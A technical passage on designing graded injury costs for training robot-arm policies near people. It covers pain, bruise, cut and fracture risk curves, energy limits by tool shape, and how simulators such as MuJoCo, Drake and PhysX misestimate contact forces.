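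Measurements of serious injury also support using energy as the metric. Zanella and colleagues cite skull tests in which the energy needed for fracture varied less across the tested loading rates than peak force or stress. But most such data come from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they cover fractures much better than the minor injuries an ordinary robot arm is likely to cause.

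The main weakness of energy as a metric is that it does not include contact area. The pressure limit can be used to add it, since a small contact of area A permits a force of only p_max·A and hence an energy of (p_max·A)²/2K. Halving a small contact area therefore cuts the energy limit to a quarter. The permitted speed rises in proportion to the area only until the separate force limit applies, although Zanella and colleagues say that it keeps rising.

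Designers need a separate energy limit for each shape of sharp tool. Thumm and colleagues allow 0.49 J for a blunt contact with a clamped hand, but 0.11 J for a sheet, 0.05 J for a wedge and 0.02 J for a pointed corner. For the arm at the table, 0.02 J corresponds to a speed of 0.10 m/s.

Limits expressed in the same unit can also describe different harms. For a free hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 2.0 J with a wedge but only 0.49 J with a blunt surface, although a wedge is no safer. The blunt limit comes from pain data and the wedge limit from cuts in pig skin. Their limit for the face, 0.11 J, corresponds to 128 N at the ISO stiffness. This is about twice the 65 N force limit, although the specification does not permit doubling for the face. The 65 N limit corresponds to 0.028 J.

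Transferred energy also doesn't include what happens after maximum compression. A heavy robot that knocks a free hand aside keeps most of its energy, and Zanella and colleagues warn that this can cause further movement after the impact. The formula would give a low value for the first impact even if the robot then threw the person off balance.

Motors are a more common source of error, because the derivation assumes that no outside force acts during the collision. If the arm hits a clamped hand at the permitted 0.49 m/s while its motors keep pushing with a steady 50 N, the push raises the energy stored in the hand from 0.49 to 0.71 J and the peak force from 271 to 326 N, although the kinetic energy at contact is the same. In slow contact, the motors supply nearly all the energy. An arm moving at 0.05 m/s carries 0.005 J, about 1% of the hand's limit, but if its motors can press with 300 N,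 the hand ends up storing 0.6 J.

Continued pushing would also explain why DLR's arm compressed a dummy's chest more when the chest was trapped, even though the spring model predicts almost no difference for a 4 kg arm. A cost based on impact energy therefore needs a second term for the force the motors can keep applying.

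## Writing the graded cost

A training cost has to turn the peak force or transferred energy of a contact into one number. Because training averages this cost over many episodes, two formulas that rank single contacts in the same order can still lead to different policies.

### Three formulas

The simplest graded cost measures how far a contact exceeds its limit:

$$c_{\text{excess}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{E}{E_{\max}}-1\right)$$

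E is the transferred energy and E_max is the energy limit for the body part. The cost is 0 up to the limit and 1 at twice the limit. Dividing by E_max puts different body parts on a common scale. At 1 m/s, the arm at the table transfers seven times as much energy to a free chest as to a free hand, but only about twice as much relative to each body part's limit.

A pain curve gives a cost with a clearer meaning, the share of people whom the contact would hurt:

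$$c_{\text{share}}=P(F)$$

For the hand, P(F) is the log-logistic pain curve for the back of the hand at peak force F. An average of 0.1 per episode then means one person in pain for every ten episodes. But this cost cannot exceed 1, however severe the contact. A severity-weighted cost adds the other harms:

$$c_{\text{severity}}=\sum_i w_i\,P_i,\qquad i\in\{\text{pain, bruise, cut, fracture}\}$$

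P_i is the probability of harm i and w_i is its weight. The table applies the formulas to the 4 kg arm striking a free hand, with weights of 1 for pain, 10 for a bruise, 100 for a cut and 1,000 for a fracture. These weights are arbitrary. The Abbreviated Injury Scale cannot supply weights because its levels only rank injuries by severity, but a developer could base them on days of lost work or compensation payments.

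| | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 99 N | 198 N | 396 N |
| Transferred energy | 0.07 J | 0.26 J | 1.04 J |
| Excess over the 0.49 J limit | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Share of people hurt | 0.085 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Severity-weighted cost, blunt link | 0.10 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| Cut term alone, pointed corner | 0 | 25 | 54 |

The excess cost is the same for the two slower impacts, although the faster of them hurts about six times as many people. Dropping the "−1" and the maximum would fix this, since the plain ratio E/E_max rises from 0.13 to 0.53 to 2.13 across the three impacts. The share of people hurt changes little at high speeds. Doubling the speed again, to 4 m/s, would raise it only from 0.94 to 0.995, so using it as the cost would do little to train a policy that already hits hard to slow down.

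### Bruises, cuts and fractures

The severity-weighted cost is only as accurate as its four probabilities, and only the one for pain comes from a well-measured curve. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues studied bruises in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023). They struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then fitted a model that gives an injury limit for any chosen percentile of people.

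The table assumes, more crudely, that bruising takes three times as much force as pain and that the two thresholds vary equally between people. Some volunteer studies suggest a factor of about three, but Behrens and Elkmann's pilot study found injuries below the pain threshold. If bruises and pain began at the same force, the cost at 1 m/s would be 6.0 instead of 0.76.

A cut curve needs the proportion of impacts at each force that cut the skin, so the data must include impacts that did not. In the pendulum tests with the heavier body mass, Kirschner and colleagues measured the average force of the impacts that broke the skin as 514 N for the wedge, 448 N for the pointed corner and 568 N for the sheet. These averages are not thresholds, because running more fast impacts would have raised them even though the skin was no tougher.

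The cut row therefore uses the rates by speed for the lighter body mass. These rates probably understate the risk. The impacts set to 1 m/s averaged 1.03 m/s, so the 25% rate below 1 m/s must come mostly from slower impacts. A blunt link has no cut term in this example.

Fractures have the largest weight and the least relevant data. *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* (2019) reports blows to the backs of 21 cadaver hands whose joints were free to move. The force with a 50% risk of injury was 3.0 kN for the knuckles and 4.2 kN for the middle finger joints. The paper fits a Weibull curve, which for the knuckles has the form

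$$P(F)=1-\exp\left[-\ln 2\,\left(\frac{F}{3000\ \text{N}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

where k sets the steepness. The arm produces only 396 N at 2 m/s, far below the 50% point, so the predicted risk depends heavily on k. With k = 4, the value behind the table, the risk is 0.02%. With k = 2 it is 1.2%, and the total cost at 2 m/s rises from 3.3 to 15. A guess about steepness can therefore outweigh all the pain data.

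Setting the fracture term to zero at ordinary robot speeds would not be safe either. *Simulation of low-energy impacts on the human hand*, which deals with mining and heavy industry, reports that relatively small objects can break hand bones at 1.3 to 1.6 m/s. A developer should compute the cost with several plausible fracture curves and check whether the trained policy changes. If it does, a separate limit on severe contacts is better than a weight that looks more precise than it is.

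### How the cost grows with speed

In the spring model, doubling the speed doubles the peak force and quadruples the transferred energy. For a head impact with the same pulse length, it multiplies the Head Injury Criterion by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. All three quantities rise with speed, so ranking contacts with one body part by any of them gives the same order. When training adds up the values from several contacts, the ranking of the totals can depend on which quantity is used.

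Suppose one policy strikes a free hand twice at 1 m/s, and another strikes it once at 2 m/s. If the cost is peak force summed over blows, both policies score 396 N. A cost based on transferred energy makes the fast blow twice as bad as the two slow ones, and a cost that grows with speed as HIC does makes it 2.8 times as bad. If the cost is the share of people hurt, the slow blows are worse, because together they hurt 1.09 people on average and the fast blow hurts 0.94. With the severity weights above, the fast blow is again about twice as bad.

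Harm does not scale with any single power of speed. At low forces, doubling the force multiplies the share of people hurt by up to 13, a steeper rise than HIC's, but at high forces the pain curve is almost flat. Zanella and colleagues point out that pain is not proportional to energy either, since a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. It is therefore better to pass the computed force or energy through a curve fitted to injuries than to use the raw quantity as the cost.

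Measures of harm can also give conflicting results when both the mass and the speed of the striking object vary. *Assessing transferred energy in drone impacts using rigid impactor tests* compares injury predictions for 30 impacts. One model based on kinetic energy had a squared correlation (R²) of 0.68 to 0.69 with predictions from car-safety measures such as HIC. A second energy model reached 0.88 to 0.89. Some difference is expected, because the energy models predict deaths and the car-safety models predict non-fatal injuries. But with an R² of 0.68, about a third of the variation in one prediction is unrelated to the other, so a policy could lower one cost without lowering the other.

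### Limits and risk curves

Safety standards treat a limit as pass or fail and do not distinguish among contacts on the same side of it. Researchers in injury biomechanics usually fit a risk curve instead, which gives a probability of harm at every load.

The case for a pass-or-fail limit is mostly practical. An inspector can measure whether a robot stays below 280 N, and nobody has to decide how many bruises are as bad as one fracture. The available data may also be too limited to justify a finely graded cost. But a policy trained only against a limit gets no extra reward for staying well below it. If moving faster earns more reward, the arm will tend to approach a free hand at the permitted 1.37 m/s, where the pain curve predicts that about 80% of people would feel pain, compared with 23% at half that speed.

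The chest limit permits even more pain. According to the published curves for blunt blows to the breastbone, an impact at the ISO limit of 280 N would hurt more than 95% of both men and women. Half that force would still hurt about 78% of men and 96% of women. The sample was small, but these proportions are so high that a larger sample is unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

Limits in other fields can permit serious injury too. The US standard for body armour allows a stopped bullet to push the armour in by up to 44 mm. *Experimental and numerical replication of blunt ballistic impact on a male thorax* estimates a 45% risk of rib fracture at that depth, based on few documented cases. That risk may be acceptable for body armour, which prevents a much worse injury, but nothing comparable justifies it for a robot reaching across a table.

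The percentile used to set a limit determines how many people it doesn't protect. ISO's pressure limits use the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. Behrens and colleagues compared existing pain limits with the 25th percentile of their injury thresholds, the load at which a quarter of people would have a bruise or swelling. They concluded that pain limits give suitable protection against impact injuries, though not at every body location. This is more reassuring than the earlier pilot, but the study had only 22 volunteers, so a quarter of them is just five or six people.

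Risk curves have faults of their own. *Investigation of the THOR Anthropomorphic Test Device for Predicting Occupant Injuries*, a study of spacecraft landings, uses this curve for a forearm fracture under a bending moment M in newton-metres:

$$P(M)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(M-66.2)/15}}$$

At zero load, the formula gives a risk of 1.2%. The study's limit for normal operation is a 1% risk of moderate or worse injury, so the permitted moment is zero. In training, the same curve with a fracture weight of 1,000 would add a cost of 12 to a contact with no force. The log-logistic and Weibull curves avoid this error because both give zero risk at zero load.

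A risk curve combined with an average budget can also permit contacts that a standard forbids. With a budget of 0.1 people hurt per episode, a policy could strike someone's hand at 2 m/s in one episode out of ten, even though the force would be 40% above the ISO limit. To combine the curve with the limit, a developer can use the curve to grade contacts below the limit and give all contacts above it a separate, much smaller budget.

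### Energy limits for different tool shapes

The cost also needs limits for tools that are not blunt. The most complete set comes from SARA shield, a run-time safety system by Thumm and colleagues. They list the following limits in joules, where "corner" is the pointed tetrahedron from the pig-skin experiments:

| Contact and tool shape | Hand | Lower arm | Upper arm | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
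| Free, blunt | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Free, wedge | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Free, corner | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Free, sheet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Clamped, blunt | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Clamped, wedge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clamped, corner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clamped, sheet | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

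The blunt limits are based on pain and the sharp limits on visible injury, except that the sharp limits for free contact with the face use the blunt value. This is why a free hand may receive 2.0 J from a wedge but only 0.49 J from a blunt link.

In a system that only caps speed, this inconsistency lets the robot move somewhat too fast with a wedge. In training, the policy can exploit it. Thumm and colleagues compare these limits with kinetic energy, which is 2 J for the arm at the table at 1 m/s. Dividing that energy by each limit gives a cost of 4.1 for a blunt link, 2.2 for a sheet and 1.0 for a wedge. A policy that can choose how to turn the robot's wrist could cut its cost by three quarters by approaching people with the wedge first.

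The table probably also mixes two kinds of energy. The blunt limits were calculated from the energy stored in the compressed body part. The pendulum tests recorded the robot's mass and speed, so the wedge limit is most likely a kinetic energy. When a 4 kg robot mass hits the lighter of the two body masses, about 39% of its kinetic energy goes into compression, so 2.0 J of kinetic energy becomes about 0.8 J of compression energy. This conversion narrows the gap, but the wedge still has the higher limit.

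The quickest fix is to cap every sharp limit at the blunt limit for the same body part. This changes only three entries, all for free contact. The hand limits for the wedge and the sheet fall to 0.49 J, and the lower-arm limit for the wedge falls to 1.3 J. In these three cases, the sharp shape then has the same cost as a blunt link, not a higher one.

It is better to give each tool shape s two limits, one for pain and one for cuts, and add the results:

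$$c=w_{\text{pain}}\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{pain},s}}+w_{\text{cut}}\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{cut},s}}$$

The cut term is zero for a blunt link. For a wedge, the pain term should be at least as large as for a blunt link, and the cut term is added to it, so a sharper tool can never have a lower cost. Each term must use the same kind of energy as its limit.

Nobody has measured the pain limit for a wedge on the hand, but the volunteer studies suggest that it is well below the blunt limit of 0.49 J. Across the body, causing pain in the Fraunhofer tests took 1.3 to 2.7 times as much force with the broad foam disc as with the small plunger. Stored energy grows with the square of force, so if the stiffness were the same, the plunger's limit would be between 0.07 and 0.29 J. A real wedge is sharper than the plunger, so its limit is probably lower still. Until better data exist, a consistent cost requires,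 at a minimum, using the blunt pain limit for every shape.

### Charging a contact for its peak

Reinforcement learning adds up the cost over time steps, but the harm from a single impact depends mainly on its peak. A simple sum of forces can therefore rank contacts badly. When the arm hits a free hand at 1 m/s, contact lasts about 8 milliseconds, and in a simulator with 1-millisecond steps the forces add up to about 1,040 N. If the arm presses on the hand with 50 N for one second, they add up to 50,000 N. The sum makes the press 48 times as bad as the impact, although the impact would hurt about half of all people and the press would hurt few.

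To avoid this, the training code can keep a running maximum m of the contact force and add to the cost only when the force reaches a new peak:

$$m_t=\max(m_{t-1},F_t),\qquad c_t=g(m_t)-g(m_{t-1})$$

Here g is the chosen cost curve, such as the share of people hurt. If the force rises from 0 to 99 N and then to 198 N, the two steps add costs of 0.085 and about 0.46, for a total of 0.55 over the whole impact. Later steps at a lower force add nothing. The learning algorithm needs m as an input, because otherwise the same force would appear to have a different cost at different times.

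The code resets m when the contact ends. It also needs a second running maximum, with a curve fitted to slow contact, for pressing that lasts longer than 0.5 seconds. Without this second maximum, an arm could knock a hand once and then hold it against the table at no further cost.

### Many mild contacts or one severe one

The budget applies to an average, so the policy can trade one kind of harm for another even when the cost of each single contact is well chosen. Over 1,000 episodes, one contact of severity 100 averages 0.1 per episode, and so do 100 contacts of severity 1. Raising the weight on severe harm increases the number of mild contacts that equal one severe contact, but a large enough reduction in mild contacts can still offset a severe one.

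Separate budgets prevent this exchange:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{pain}}]\le d_{\text{pain}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{cut}}]\le d_{\text{cut}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{fracture}}]\le d_{\text{fracture}}$$

N is the expected number of people who suffer each harm in an episode. If the budget is 0.1 for pain and 0.0001 for cuts, avoiding painful knocks does not raise the limit on cuts. The developer no longer needs to weight the categories against each other, but has to choose a tolerable rate for each harm.

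A tail-risk constraint limits the cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost. A common version limits conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost over a set fraction of episodes, the worst ones. In the example, the worst 1% is ten episodes, and their mean cost is 10 for the policy with one severe contact and 1 for the policy with 100 mild ones. A ceiling of 2 would therefore reject only the first policy. The fraction has to be small, because over the worst 10% of episodes both policies have a mean cost of 1.

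Separate budgets are easier to explain to a regulator, because each one limits how often a particular injury may happen. A tail-risk constraint is more useful when the developer cannot sort contacts into clear categories. Both fail when the severe event is too rare to appear in training. If a policy breaks a finger once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no fracture. From such a batch, the developer would estimate a fracture rate of zero and a tail risk that leaves out fractures.

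### The cost of a contact that could happen

One way to learn from rare events is to assign a cost before anyone is hit. A potential-contact cost is the harm that would follow if the robot touched the person now. It can use the same ratio as before:

$$c_{\text{potential}}=\max_{(i,j)\ \text{that could touch}}\ \frac{E_{ij}}{E_{\max,ij}}$$

E_ij is the energy that robot link i would transfer to body part j. Zanella and colleagues describe earlier controllers that use similar ideas. One considers every pairing of a robot link with a body region, and another adjusts its limit on transferred energy based on the robot's distance from the person.

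SARA shield contains a pass-or-fail version of this cost. For each link and body part, Thumm and colleagues require either that no contact is possible in the period they check or that the link's kinetic energy is below the limit. If a hand at the table is 30 cm from the arm and approaches at 1.6 m/s, the maximum speed they assume, the two could meet in about 0.12 seconds. A graded cost would therefore include this hand if it covered the next 0.2 seconds, but not if it covered only the next 0.1 seconds.

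The cost must also predict whether the contact would be free or clamped. Thumm and colleagues assume that clamping is possible only if three conditions hold:

- The body part could touch a fixed surface or a second robot link.
- The gap between the robot and that surface is no wider than the body part.
- Some point on the robot link could be moving towards the surface.

If two hands could be trapped together, their thicknesses are added and the lower of the two limits is used. Switching between the free and clamped limits can make the cost jump. For a wedge near a hand, the limit in the paper's table falls from 2.0 J to 0.05 J, so the cost rises fortyfold as soon as clamping becomes possible.

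The potential-contact cost gives the policy far more to learn from than a cost on actual contacts, because every step near a person produces a value, even if nobody is touched in 1,000 episodes. The calculation needs only the arm's pose and speed, the person's position and a few constants. But the potential-contact cost also penalizes fast movements that would have missed the person, and like any cost based on impact energy, it needs a separate term for sustained pressing.

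Adding this cost over time steps weakens the effect of speed. Suppose the arm passes a hand along a 60 cm path and the cost is computed 100 times a second. At 1 m/s the pass takes 60 steps of 0.26 J each, for a total of 15.7 J. At 0.5 m/s it takes 120 steps of 0.065 J, for a total of 7.8 J. Halving the speed halves the total, although it cuts the energy of any one contact to a quarter. If the cost used peak force instead, slowing down from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s would not reduce the total at all.

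Whether this is a mistake depends on how contacts happen. If the person may reach out at any moment, a slower pass gives them more time to reach into the arm's path, and the sum correctly includes this longer exposure. If the person stays still and the danger is an error in the arm's path, the extra time adds no risk, so the highest value during the pass is the better cost. When a developer can estimate the probability of contact at each step, multiplying it by the harm covers both cases and turns the potential-contact cost into an estimate of expected harm.

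A developer can use both kinds of cost in the same training run. The potential-contact cost works well as the learning signal because it is available at every step. The budget is better set on actual contacts, because people outside the project can understand and judge a limit such as one painful knock in 1,000 episodes.

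## What the simulator must model

A budget on actual contacts depends on the simulator's estimate of how hard each contact is. Developers designed most robot-learning simulators to reproduce how robots and objects move, not the forces between them over a few milliseconds. The simulated force of the same collision can therefore vary widely with how the solver handles contact.

### One collision, several forces

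Suppose the arm at the table hits a free hand at 1 m/s. The 4 kg arm and the 0.6 kg hand have a reduced mass μ of 0.52 kg, and the ISO stiffness K for the hand is 75 N/mm. If the flesh acts as a spring, the peak force and the length of the contact are

$$F_{\text{peak}}=v\sqrt{\mu K}=1\times\sqrt{0.522\times 75{,}000}\approx 198\ \text{N},\qquad t_{\text{contact}}=\pi\sqrt{\mu/K}\approx 8.3\ \text{ms}$$

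If the simulator treats the hand as rigid, nothing compresses and there is no force curve to find a peak in. The solver calculates only the impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts, that stops the two bodies from moving into each other. Without rebound, this impulse is μv, or 0.52 N·s, and the solver applies all of it in a single time step of length h. The force reading is the average over that step:

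$$F_{\text{reading}}=\frac{\mu v}{h}:\qquad 0.522\times 60\approx 31\ \text{N},\qquad 0.522\times 1{,}000\approx 522\ \text{N}$$

The table adds two other step rates and a clamped hand, for which μ is the arm's full 4 kg. The share of people hurt comes from the pain curve for the back of the hand.

| Contact model | Force on free hand | Share of people hurt | Force on clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
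| Spring, 75 N/mm | 198 N | 55% | 548 N |
| Rigid, 60 steps per second | 31 N | 0.1% | 240 N |
| Rigid, 100 steps per second | 52 N | 0.9% | 400 N |
| Rigid, 500 steps per second | 261 N | 77% | 2,000 N |
| Rigid, 1,000 steps per second | 522 N | 98% | 4,000 N |

Raising the simulation rate from 60 to 1,000 steps per second changes the predicted share of people hurt by the same contact from almost none to almost all. At 60 steps per second, the simulated force on even the clamped hand stays below the ISO impact limit of 280 N, although the spring model puts it at nearly twice that limit. A force cost based on these simulations therefore depends partly on the solver settings, and a developer who shortens the time step for accuracy also unintentionally tightens the harm budget.

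Rebound has a similar effect. A rigid contact with full rebound needs twice the impulse of one with no rebound, so the force reading doubles. The spring's peak force stays at 198 N because it occurs before the bodies separate.

Fixing the time step and rescaling the rigid readings would not correct the ratios between body parts. The rigid reading is proportional to μ, while the spring model's peak force is proportional to √(μK). In the spring model, the arm hits a free chest with 302 N, about 1.5 times the force on the hand, but the rigid reading for the chest is seven times the reading for the hand. A policy trained on the rigid readings would protect chests far more than hands. The rigid reading also leaves out stiffness, so a soft abdomen and a hard forehead with the same effective mass would have the same cost.

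The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is even more sensitive to the time step. If the arm hits a free 4.5 kg head at 1 m/s without rebound, the head reaches 0.47 m/s in one step. The resulting HIC is 0.23 at 60 steps per second and 16 at 1,000 steps per second, a 68-fold difference.

Sustained pressing doesn't have this problem. If the arm presses on the hand with a steady 50 N, the solver applies an impulse of 0.83 N·s per step at 60 steps per second and 0.05 N·s at 1,000, and dividing by the step length gives 50 N both times. A rigid simulator can therefore supply the force for the quasi-static phase, provided it models the motors and their controller correctly.

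### What each metric needs

The metrics differ greatly in how much physics they require.

| Metric | What the simulator must represent |
|---|---|
| Transferred energy | Reflected mass, closing speed, effective body mass, clamping |
| Peak force | The same, plus tissue stiffness and time steps short enough to catch the peak |
| Sustained force | Motor torque limits, the controller's reaction to contact, surfaces that can trap a body part |
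| Pressure | Force, contact area and the spread of the load across that area |
| Cuts | Reflected mass, speed, edge shape, sliding across the skin, clamping |
| Head Injury Criterion | Head mass, stiffness of the scalp and skull, head acceleration throughout the impact |
| Chest compression and viscous criterion | Depth, stiffness and damping of the chest, and how long the robot keeps pushing |

A simulator computes the reflected mass from the arm's pose and link masses, but it may leave out the inertia of the motors. A motor's rotor spins much faster than the joint it drives, so a gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 1 kg·m² at the joint. If that joint swings a uniform 6 kg rod that is 1 m long, the reflected mass at the tip rises from 2 to 3 kg, and the peak force on a clamped hand rises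 by 22%. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) left the simulator Bullet out of its tests on a two-legged robot because Bullet does not natively model this inertia. For an arm with flexible joints, the simulator must also model the joint springs, because they keep the rotor's inertia from affecting the first few milliseconds of an impact.

The simulated person must be able to recoil. If the figure follows a recorded motion regardless of what hits it, every contact is in effect clamped. A jointed body that moves when struck avoids this error, but it needs anatomical masses rather than the ISO effective masses. Zanella and colleagues give about 1.4 kg for a man's forearm, whereas the ISO value is 2 kg because it includes the part of the upper arm and shoulder that recoils with the forearm. A jointed model already contains the upper arm, so using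 2 kg for the forearm would count that part twice.

To model clamping, the simulator must also treat surrounding objects as solid. If a table appears only in the policy's camera images, the simulated hand passes through it, and the arm can never trap the hand against it.

Contact stiffness has to include any padding on the robot. Padding and flesh act as two springs in series, so a 25 N/mm pad over a 75 N/mm hand gives a combined stiffness of 19 N/mm. This halves the peak force on the free hand to 99 N, as long as the pad does not compress completely. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) provides data for fitting such a model. It covers 2,250 measured collisions by three robots with and without a commercial protective skin, and separates the effect of the skin's padding from that of its built-in sensor on the robot's reaction.

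Contact area is the hardest quantity to obtain. In MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, each contact acts at a single point, according to the *Computation* chapter of its documentation. A point has no area, so the simulator cannot calculate pressure. One friction setting describes the width of the contact patch, but the user has to enter it. For a pressure or cut metric, the developer must therefore label every robot link and tool in advance with a contact area or an edge shape.

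Finally, the training code must sample the force often enough to capture its peak. For the 8.3-millisecond contact with the free hand, sampling every millisecond underestimates the peak by at most 2%, every 2 milliseconds by up to 7%, and every 5 milliseconds by up to 42%. If the code reads the force only when the policy chooses an action, say every 20 milliseconds, the whole contact falls between two readings 59% of the time. The code should therefore update the running maximum force at every physics step.

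### How simulators soften contact

Exact rigid contact with friction is slow to compute, and a realistic spring needs short time steps. With a common integration method, an undamped 75 N/mm spring between the arm and the hand becomes unstable at steps longer than 2√(μ/K), or about 5.3 milliseconds. Simulators therefore use approximations that change the peak force.

MuJoCo uses a regulariser, a term that lets bodies overlap slightly, to make the solver's problem easier and give it a single solution. Users can make a contact almost rigid, but not perfectly rigid. While two bodies overlap, the solver's target acceleration separates them as a damped spring would. Users normally set this spring through a time constant T and a damping ratio. The defaults are 0.02 seconds and 1, according to *MuJoCo Integration*, the documentation of Newton, a physics engine that can run MuJoCo's solver.

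These defaults are much too soft for a hand. At first touch, a critically damped spring with time constant T opposes the approach with an acceleration of 2v/T, so the force is roughly

$$F\approx\frac{2\mu v}{T}=\frac{2\times 0.522\times 1}{0.02}\approx 52\ \text{N}$$

This force is about a quarter of the 198 N from the tissue spring. The simulated contact lasts about 40 milliseconds instead of 8, and the surfaces overlap by about 7 mm, compared with 2.6 mm of compression in the tissue model. By the pain curve, about 1% of people would be hurt instead of 55%.

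As Acosta and colleagues point out, MuJoCo's contact stiffness is set per kilogram of moving mass, in N/(kg·m). Representing the same 75 N/mm tissue therefore takes a value of about 144,000 for the free hand but 18,750 for the clamped one. If a developer used the free-hand value for a clamped impact, the simulated force would reach about 1,500 N instead of 548 N. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes a similar approach in that simulator, where scaling by inertia makes light and heavy bodies respond consistently. This scaling helps keep a simulation stable, but it also makes simulated tissue stiffer when a heavier robot hits it, which does not happen with real tissue.

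Newton converts the material stiffness and damping that users enter into MuJoCo's two settings, but it uses the defaults if either value is zero or negative. A developer who enters the ISO stiffness and leaves the damping at zero, as the ISO collision model does, would therefore get the soft 40-millisecond contact.

Drake, a simulator often used in robotics research, suits injury metrics better in this respect. In the version that Acosta and colleagues tested, the normal force is

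$$f=k\,(1+b\,\dot\delta)\,\delta$$

where δ is the depth of overlap, k is a stiffness in N/m and b controls how much energy the contact dissipates. Neither this force nor the spring underneath it depends on the mass of the bodies, so one setting can represent the same tissue in free and clamped contacts. Bullet, by contrast, starts from rigid contact and improves its answer over repeated passes. It may stop at a fixed number of passes before the answer has settled and then corrects the remaining overlap with a spring and damper, so the number of passes can also affect the force.

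NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a common choice for training many simulated robots at once, uses a physics engine called PhysX. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Isaac Sim Contact Sensor* explains that PhysX produces an impulse, which the user divides by the time step, usually 1/60 of a second, to get a force. This calculation gives 31 N for the hand. The person who started the thread was getting zero for every impulse and force even though the simulated arm was touching a cube, and the reply suggested a rounding error in the printed values. If the sensor returned zeros during training, no collision would be penalized, so a developer should test it with a known impact before using it in a cost.

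According to NVIDIA's *Contact sensor*, the current version of the sensor takes a reading at every physics step, and its raw records contain each contact's impulse and the length of the step. The code can therefore add up the impulse over a whole collision instead of relying on a force averaged over one step. The contact sensor in the source code of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, reports only normal forces, which act perpendicular to the surface, so a cost based on it would not register a blade dragging sideways across the skin.

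The default time step can be too long even where the contact model is adequate. Genesis defaults to 0.01 seconds, which is longer than the entire contact with the free hand. Users can divide each step into substeps, and a force cost for impacts would need at least five to ten substeps per step.

### Tests against measured impacts

Acosta and colleagues compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded throws of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the cube's motion. The average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. They also used Drake and MuJoCo to replay 22 jumps by the two-legged robot Cassie, starting just before landing. Both simulators reproduced the robot's overall motion over the 50 milliseconds around the impact.

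The team concludes that such simulators are suitable for designing and testing controllers that involve impacts. This conclusion does not extend to injury costs, because the team compared motion rather than force. The motion after an impact depends on the total impulse, and a short, hard push can deliver the same impulse as a long, soft one.

A developer could tune a simulator until its motion matches a video of the real robot and still not know whether the peak forces are right. Drake reproduced the cube's motion best with a contact stiffness of 10,800 N/m, about a seventh of the ISO value for a hand, although acrylic on wood is far harder than flesh. At that stiffness, the arm would hit the free hand with only about 75 N. Much stiffer contacts reproduced the cube's motion about as well, and for Cassie, MuJoCo's results hardly depended on its stiffness setting.

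MuJoCo's contacts with the cube also lasted longer and had lower peak forces than those in the other two simulators, and no setting removed the effect across all the throws. A cost based on MuJoCo's contact force may therefore understate hard impacts even after careful tuning. The throws that all three simulators reproduced badly often involved an edge or corner of the cube sliding on the table. Edges and corners are also the shapes that cut skin, so the simulators seem least reliable for the contacts where shape matters most.

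Calibrating the simulated contact force requires force recordings. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) describes a test rig that records force, speed and displacement together while a KUKA arm hits stand-ins for parts of the human body. The study uses the recordings to fit several contact models, including classical formulas, such as the one in Drake, and machine-learning models. A developer with similar recordings could adjust the simulated contact until its peak force and duration both match the measurements, which is not possible with the cube data.

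### The controller during clamping

In a clamped contact, the robot's controller can determine the force. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) divides such a contact into two phases. At first, as the arm starts to fall behind its planned motion, the controller makes it push harder, so the arm holds its speed while the force rises. Once the force or torque passes the safety threshold, the robot makes an emergency stop, in which each joint brakes as hard as it can. The force keeps rising until the contact point stops moving, so the peak depends on the distance the robot covers after first touch.

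Every millimetre of that distance adds 75 N on a hand. Suppose the arm traps a hand at 0.25 m/s, begins to brake when the force reaches 100 N and slows down at 10 m/s². It moves 1.3 mm before braking and 3.1 mm while braking:

$$F_{\text{peak}}=F_{\text{threshold}}+K\,\frac{v^2}{2a}=100+75{,}000\times\frac{0.25^2}{2\times 10}\approx 334\ \text{N}$$

Without the motors' push, the two-mass model predicts only 137 N at this speed. A simulator that leaves out the controller would therefore report a force below the slow-contact limit of 140 N, even though the robot in this example exceeds the impact limit. Kirschner and colleagues found a similar gap with their trapped measuring device.

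Herbster and colleagues tested their model on several collaborative robots and reported mixed results, with measurements confirming it for some robots but not for others. They still expect the model to improve workplace planning, because companies currently have to find safe speeds through expensive experiments. Given the mixed results, a developer should check the model against the particular robot before using it as the basis for a training cost.

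*An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever et al., 2022), from the robot manufacturer ABB, adds the robot's sensitivity to collisions to the ISO model and checks the result against collision measurements from an ABB robot. Developers can easily get the sensitivity setting for a robot they own, but the cost used to train a policy may be misleading if someone later makes the robot less sensitive.

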